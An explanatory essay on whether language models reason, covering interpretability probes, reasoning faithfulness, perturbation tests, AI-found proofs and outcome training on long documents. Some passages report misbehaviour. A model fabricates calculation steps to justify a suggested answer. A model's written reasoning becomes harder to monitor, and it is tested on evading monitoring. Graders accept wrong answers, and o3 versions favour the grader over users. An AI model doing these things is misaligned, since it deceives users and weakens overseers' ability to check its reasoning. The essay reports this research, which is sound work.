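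To find out how, they trained a separate small network, called a probe, to read the position from Othello-GPT's internal vectors. The probe identified with few errors whether each square was empty, black or white. Because a probe might pick up information that the model doesn't use, they also changed the vectors as if one disc had switched colour. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so its predictions depended on an internal record of the position.

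This refutes the claim that next-token prediction can only produce a table of which words follow which. But Othello is an easy case. The board position determines which moves are legal, so tracking it helps predict every token, whereas tracking Ruth's key helps predict only a few words in a whole novel.

The evidence that Wyatt and colleagues cite for foresight in language models is weaker. Simple probes could predict two or three tokens ahead from the middle layers of GPT-J-6B, an older open model, but the next few words are often easy to guess without planning.

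In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) broke the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, and traced how the features affected one another. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and helped to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

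That is a two-step inference within a single pass, and the experimenters could change its intermediate result. They also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was reasoning and using an association at the same time. Even for one sentence, there may be no single answer to whether a model is reasoning or using an association.

The same study looked at rhyme. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the experimenters suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". It had chosen the ending first and then written a line to reach it, which a model that generates text purely from local context couldn't do.

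Next-token training could teach a model to plan a rhyme in advance, because knowing the rhyme also helps it predict the words leading up to it. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through later training, so we can't attribute this planning to pretraining alone. The tracing method also captures only part of what happens in the network, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

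### When the written steps aren't the reason for the answer

A model's written reasoning can mislead readers about how the model works, although it seems to offer an easier way to find out. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation it couldn't do and a suggested answer. The model worked backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate number that would lead to it, then presented the steps as an ordinary calculation.

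Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) collects several related findings:

- Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse.
- Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could do the work of a readable chain of thought in some cases.
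- Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the written steps in leading open models had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions.

Kambhampati says that models do "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the extra words they generate add material to the context that makes a good answer more likely, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses earlier findings against AI reasoning as the result of a training quirk in obsolete models, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

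Even apparent moments of insight may mean less than they seem to. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether small models change their approach in the middle of a maths problem because they are uncertain, and finds that such changes are no more common when the model's output is more uncertain.

These results show that a written explanation is poor evidence of how a model reached its answer, but not that the model reached it without reasoning. In the Dallas example, the model wrote no steps and still used Texas as an intermediate result. The finding that half the steps can be removed implies that some of the others matter. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes identifying those steps by revealing a trace bit by bit and measuring how the probabilities of the possible answers change.

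There is good reason to think that models rely on their written steps to solve hard problems. Opus 4.6, for example, did far worse at finding words in alphabetical order with its reasoning switched off. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning on simple tasks and needs fewer written steps, which makes it harder to monitor. But when told to evade monitoring, it still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks need. If the written text played no part in solving the problem, the model should easily be able to write about something else.

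### Changing the names and numbers

Researchers have run real tests like the one that changes the exchanges in the novel, and early language models often failed them. Bender and Koller cite a 2019 study of BERT, a Google model that did surprisingly well at judging arguments. When the researchers added versions of the examples with one part negated, BERT's accuracy fell to chance because it had been relying on particular words.

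Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) made this kind of test popular with *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 school maths problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy varied between versions and was usually lower than on the original problems. Some variation was expected by chance, since a model that gets 95% right has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points on 100 questions.

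Adding an irrelevant remark reduced accuracy much more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. This is a failure to reason, even if a pupil might make the same mistake because school problems rarely mention a number for no reason.

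Reasoning models still made these mistakes, but less often. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues changed competition problems just enough that the original method no longer worked. Scores fell by 16.5% for o1-mini and 12.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, though the new problems may also have been harder. Rajeev and colleagues (2025) found that adding a remark about how much cats sleep could more than double a reasoning model's chance of a wrong answer. The absolute increase can still be small, since doubling an error rate of 2% gives 4%.

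The long extracts from Shakespeare placed before maths problems were also irrelevant text, but they lowered newer reasoning models' scores by less than ten points. One would expect a larger drop from a system that only matches the surface of a question to its training data.

New puzzles are another way to rule out memorised answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar environments that they have to figure out. OpenAI used its own set-up and changed two settings, but says the changes don't specifically target the test. A model can still get a high score with a poor method. According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models had solved many visual puzzles from an earlier collection using superficial shortcuts instead of the intended ideas. Like the two networks that add, models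 with the same score may fail in very different places when the puzzles change.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematical proofs are a much harder test of behaviour, because one invalid step makes the whole proof invalid. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is extremely hard. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the proof has a version for the proof checker Lean, and Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

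GPT-6 Astra also helped prove new results about prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186.

A model can't recall a proof that nobody has written, and a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, however convincing the text sounds. Systems built on language models can therefore produce long, valid and original arguments. A defender of approximate retrieval could say that these systems assemble new proofs from familiar pieces. Mathematicians do that too, so the difference between such retrieval and reasoning is hard to state in a way that an experiment could test.

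The proofs are weaker evidence about how reliably a model reasons without help. A model that proposes a valid and useful next step only once in 100 tries could finish a 1,000-step proof in about 100,000 tries if a checker rejected the other steps, but it would practically never finish without one. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean as its checker. A better example of unaided reasoning is the unit distance problem in geometry, which an OpenAI model solved in one attempt in May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. Bubeck said the model had reasoned without Lean. OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, so outsiders can't check exactly how it found the proof, though they can check the proof itself.

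The proofs also don't show how much next-token training contributed. OpenAI credits advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra, and some systems add search or large numbers of agents. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Othello-GPT can only name legal moves, but it is still better evidence of what next-token prediction can produce by itself than any of these proofs.

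## What changes when models are trained on whether the answer is right?

Models that practise on questions with checkable answers usually get better at reasoning over long documents, and much of the gain carries over to inputs longer than those in training. The method's main weakness is that a model learns little from questions it never gets right.

### Scoring an attempt instead of a text

Next-token loss scores a model's prediction of every token in a text the developer supplies. In outcome training, the model writes its own attempt at answering a question, and the whole attempt gets one score based on its result.

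The updates are more alike than that sounds. Outcome training changes the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i\sum_t \nabla\log p(y_{i,t}\mid\text{novel},\text{question},y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1})$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$, and the gradient $\nabla\log p$ points towards parameters that make this token more probable. The number $A_i$, called the advantage, is positive for good attempts and negative for bad ones. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same expression with every $A_i$ equal to one and a text that somebody else wrote. So outcome training still adjusts next-token probabilities, but on the model's own output, including the mistakes that a model never sees under teacher forcing.

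### Eight attempts at the question about the key

Most long-context studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the advantage of each depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *QwenLong-L1*, used groups of eight. For the question "Who holds the key at the end?", with a reward of 1 for "Dora" and 0 for any other name, a group could look like this:

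| Attempt | What the model does | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds and follows every exchange | Dora | 1 | 1.73 |
| 2 | Misses chapters 12 and 28 | Dora | 1 | 1.73 |
| 3 | Misses chapter 12 | Hugh | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Misses chapter 17 | Owen | 0 | −0.58 |
| 5 | Misses chapter 3 | Owen | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6 | Misses chapter 8 | Ruth | 0 | −0.58 |
| 7 | Finds everything, makes a mistake in chapter 28 | Hugh | 0 | −0.58 |
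| 8 | Guesses | Felix | 0 | −0.58 |

The update makes the tokens of attempts 1 and 2 more probable and those of the other six less probable. In attempt 1, the model found the exchanges and chained them, so steps like "after chapter 8, Dora has the key" become more likely.

Attempt 2 gets the same credit, although it reached the right name only because its two omissions canceled out. Attempt 7 got five updates right but gets the same penalty as a guess. These errors in credit should mostly average out over thousands of stories, because following every exchange always leads to the right name and missing one does so only occasionally.

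If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Suppose a model gets each update right 90% of the time and its mistakes never cancel out. With six exchanges, it succeeds 53% of the time, and all eight attempts fail in only about one group in 400. With sixty exchanges, it succeeds 0.18% of the time, and it learns nothing from 98.6% of the groups.

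### Training on questions about long documents

Wan and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of thought. They fine-tuned it on 5,300 worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, then trained it on outcomes with a variant of GRPO that drops groups of answers that all receive the same reward. The outcome training used only about 1,600 questions, with inputs of up to 20,000 tokens at first and 60,000 later. Fine-tuning raised the average score on seven document tests from 65.6 to 68.7, and outcome training added only 2 more points, bringing it to 70.7.

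In *QwenLong-L1.5*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 14,100 questions with inputs of up to 120,000 tokens. Its average score on six tests rose from 61.9 to 71.8. More than half of this gain came from one test, MRCR, where the score rose from 51.3 to 83.0. The training data included a similar task, finding passages in long dialogues. Scores on the other five tests rose by an average of 5.5 points.

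Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got much larger gains in *LoongRL*. They made questions harder by hiding them in the document behind a chain of random codes. The prompt gives the first code, the document pairs it with a second one somewhere, and so on until the chain reaches the question. Other chains lead to false questions. Wang and colleagues started with 277,000 questions and kept the 72,000 that a 32-billion-parameter model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts.

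On five document tests, their 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.9 to 72.4, and their 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 53.1 to 74.2. The smaller model still reached 66.2 when ordinary questions replaced the hidden ones, so most of its gain didn't depend on the chains. Neither model had learned to write long chains of thought beforehand, so there was probably more room for improvement than in Wan and colleagues' work.

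### Rewarding the evidence as well

Rewarding only the answer can also fail. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, trained models on 46,000 questions about texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Before answering, the model had to list the numbered pieces of text it needed. When only the answer was rewarded, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on RULER's question-answering tasks fell slightly, from 75.2 to 73.2. During such training, the share of needed pieces that the model listed soon stopped rising.

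Their explanation is a proof about how strongly training pushes the model to select a needed passage $j$. If the model currently selects it with probability $p_j$, the push is at most

$$p_j(1-p_j)\,\delta_j\,\Pr(\text{the other evidence that makes }j\text{ useful is selected})$$

where $\delta_j$ is the most that the passage can add to the expected reward. Suppose the model selects each of the seven passages about the key independently with probability 0.5 and needs all seven to answer. The last factor is then 1/64. For the novel with sixty exchanges, it is less than $10^{-18}$.

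Chen and colleagues therefore added a reward for listing the right passages. A right answer with perfect evidence earns 2, a right answer with none of the right passages earns 1, and a wrong answer with perfect evidence earns 0.1. Even this 0.1 matters when all eight answers are wrong, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which turns small differences into full-sized advantages. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose to 88.9. On LongBench v2, the model scored 46.5, compared with 40.2 before training and 39.8 with the answer reward alone. The drawback is that every training question needs its evidence marked, which Chen and colleagues had another language model do.

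The choice of questions may explain why an answer reward worked so well for Wang and colleagues. They removed questions that a larger model never solved, whereas Chen and colleagues removed only easy ones, so more of the groups in Chen and colleagues' training probably contained no correct answers.

Long documents also make it harder to tell which steps deserve credit. Shen and colleagues found that right and wrong attempts overlapped more in wording on questions about financial reports (a score of 45) than on competition maths (28). Penalising the whole of a wrong attempt therefore penalises many correct steps, as it does for attempt 7. *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes a remedy that scores each step by whether it is valid and relevant.

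### Fine-tuning and outcome training on the same questions

*SciTrek* (Li, Gurung and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on the same data. Its questions require counting, sorting and comparing across scientific articles, such as finding the highest number of authors on any paper. A database computes the answers. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 7,703 of these questions with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They also trained it with GRPO on the questions from *LoongRL* and *LongRLVR*.

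| Training | SciTrek | LongBench v2 | Questions on financial reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuning on SciTrek | 19.8 | 13.3 | 38.8 |
| GRPO on SciTrek | 32.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |
| GRPO on LongRLVR questions | 28.5 | 36.8 | 34.2 |
| GRPO on LoongRL questions | 25.4 | 36.1 | 33.8 |

GRPO did much better than fine-tuning on SciTrek, but it also let the model reason before answering, while the fine-tuned model learned to answer at once. A version of the same model that already reasons before answering scored 29.3 on SciTrek at 128,000 tokens without this training. Much of GRPO's gain may therefore come from writing out steps rather than from the change in objective.

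Fine-tuning also lowered the LongBench v2 score to 13.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model had evidently learned SciTrek's short answer format and stopped answering multiple-choice questions properly. GRPO avoided this, but its gains depended heavily on the training questions. The LoongRL questions hardly helped on LongBench v2 and made the model worse on financial reports.

The starting model matters too, since a model that rarely succeeds has few good attempts to learn from. Gemma3-4B scored 1.0 on SciTrek before training and reached only 5.9 with GRPO.

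### Inputs longer than those in training

Several of these studies tested models on inputs longer than any they had trained on.

| Study and model size | Longest training input, about | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 7 billion | 20,000 tokens | RULER at 128,000 | 69.4 | 76.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, 14 billion | 20,000 | RULER at 128,000 | 73.6 | 79.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, 7 billion, evidence reward | 64,000 | RULER questions at 128,000 | 58.5 | 77.0 |
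| Chen and colleagues, 14 billion, evidence reward | 64,000 | RULER questions at 128,000 | 64.4 | 83.5 |
| Shen and colleagues, 30 billion, first stage only | 20,000 | Six tests of up to 128,000 | 61.9 | 69.6 |

The gains carry over to longer inputs, at least six times as long in Wang and colleagues' work. Shen and colleagues got about three quarters of their final gain from the first stage. This makes sense if the models mainly learn a procedure, such as planning, looking up each fact and rechecking it, because the procedure is the same in a longer text.

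All these tests stayed within the models' existing context windows. For inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, Shen and colleagues used a scaffold that reads the text in chunks and keeps notes. Their trained model scored 22.5 on MRCR, compared with 4.2 for the original model in the same scaffold. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.9 by reading the whole input at once. The gain from training in the scaffold doesn't show that the training helps a model read a million tokens directly.

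### Professional PDFs

In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a model on tasks much closer to everyday work. Experts in ten fields, including law, insurance and construction, wrote questions about real PDFs, each with about 11 criteria that a good answer must meet. The documents for a task have a median length of 27 pages and a maximum of 873.

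Answering takes two or more steps in 70.9% of the tasks and at least ten in 12.4%. For example, a model may have to use a serial number to choose the right wiring diagram before tracing a wire. About a third of the tasks depend mainly on images such as charts and floor plans, so some failures come more from misreading images than from poor long-context reasoning.

Across the whole collection, the best success rate was 38.5% with a single attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, and 48.7% with three attempts. Mehta and colleagues tested their own model on the 100 public tasks of GDP.pdf. GDP.pdf includes only tasks that at least two leading models had failed, so scores on it are lower than they would be on a random selection of such work.

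They trained Kimi-K2.7, an open-weight model, on 1,465 other tasks, using its full context window. In the first round, the model learned to imitate the predictions it made when it could also see written feedback on an earlier attempt. The second round was reinforcement learning with eight attempts per task. Another language model checked each answer against every criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met, minus penalties for certain errors. Because this gives partial credit, a model can learn even when all eight attempts fall short.

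The model's answers met every criterion on 11.0% of GDP.pdf tasks before the first round of training, 13.0% after it and 24.5% after the second. The average share of criteria met rose from 66% to 76%. The average output stayed at about 9,800 tokens, so longer chains of thought can't explain the improvement. This is better evidence than SciTrek that outcome training can improve the reasoning itself.

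Success rose from 17.9% to 32.1% on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens and from 8.3% to 21.5% on longer ones, so the gain didn't noticeably shrink with length. But each prompt included a guide to the pages most likely to matter, which made the evidence easier to find.

The results are less clear on GDPval, a set of 220 office tasks that require tools. The first round raised the average score from 0.571 to 0.742. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.703, although the number of tasks on which the model earned at least 90% of the points rose from 55 to 72.

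### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether outcome training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence is about pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. For a question that a model answers correctly with probability $p$, this is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after outcome training on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them when both had many.

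A trained model can do better than the original with one attempt per problem but worse with many, if training concentrates its success on fewer problems. Suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, while the trained model has a 90% chance on 70% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt, the trained model solves 63% of the problems on average and the original solves 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the original solves 99.4% at least once on average, compared with 70% for the trained model.

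Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. They concluded that the base model limits what outcome training can achieve. Training on a stronger model's answers, however, could add new ways of reasoning. This is usually ordinary next-token training on better text, so on their account the objective that people blame for poor reasoning can extend a model's reasoning beyond that limit.

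One objection is that a model given many attempts can get the right answer by guessing. Someone who names one of the five characters at random has a 98.8% chance of naming Dora at least once in 20 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts.

Longer training may also change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer than usual, on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that outcome training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model, if the training follows a curriculum.

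Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model gives every possible token some probability, so no chain of reasoning is strictly impossible for it. The model that gets 90% of updates right would track the key through sixty exchanges about once in 560 attempts. With 1,000 attempts it would probably succeed at least once, so it already has the ability as measured by pass@k. If training on shorter stories raises its accuracy per update to 99%, it succeeds 55% of the time on the first attempt. Even if this counts only as better reliability, the original model was unusable for sixty exchanges, because picking out the one right attempt takes a checker that already knows the answer.

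The *LongRLVR* results fit the cautious view when only the answer is rewarded, since that training taught the largest model nothing useful. They also show that the same model can perform much better when trained with a better reward. However, the long-context studies mostly report accuracy on single attempts, so we can't tell from them whether the original models would have caught up if given many more attempts.

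### Reasoning before predicting the next token

Reinforcement pre-training, introduced in 2025 by Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, combines the two objectives. The model reasons in writing before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text, and it gets a reward if its prediction matches the actual continuation. At "the tin that now belonged to", it could list the six exchanges and then predict "Dora". The model still learns to predict text, but because the reward goes to the whole attempt, GRPO-style training can reinforce the reasoning that led to the right word.

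The method needs no questions or marked answers, so in principle any text can serve as training material. It also lets the model write out intermediate steps, whereas under the ordinary loss it would have to do all six updates before writing "Dora" without them. But it takes a lot of computation, because eight attempts of 1,000 tokens each mean generating 8,000 tokens to learn from one. Dong and colleagues therefore left out tokens that are easy to predict, which resembles giving more weight to key tokens in the ordinary loss.

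Matching the text is also an imperfect test of reasoning. If the author wrote "the tin that now belonged to his aunt", a model that correctly worked out "Dora" would get no reward.

Still, the method shows that next-token prediction and reasoning are compatible, since Dong and colleagues' model became better at predicting the next token by learning to reason about it first.

### Answers that are right and answers that pass

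Outcome training rewards whatever the grader accepts, which may not be the right answer. Wang and colleagues' grader accepts an answer that contains the reference answer or is part of it. This allows for differences in wording. Their model scored 72.4 with this grader, compared with 65.2 when a language model did the grading. But if the reference answer is "Dora", a reply that names all five characters would also pass, and training would reinforce this if a model ever tried it.

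Grading mistakes do the most harm on hard questions. Suppose a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, and the model tracks the key through sixty exchanges correctly 0.18% of the time. The accepted answers would then include about eleven wrong ones for every right one. When the grader accepts only one answer in a group of eight and that answer is wrong, the attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, more than either right attempt got in the table above.

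A model may also learn to seek the grader's approval in general. Højmark and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Asked about a long contract, such a model might give an answer that a grader would accept even where the contract contradicts it, and a user who hasn't read the contract would have trouble noticing.
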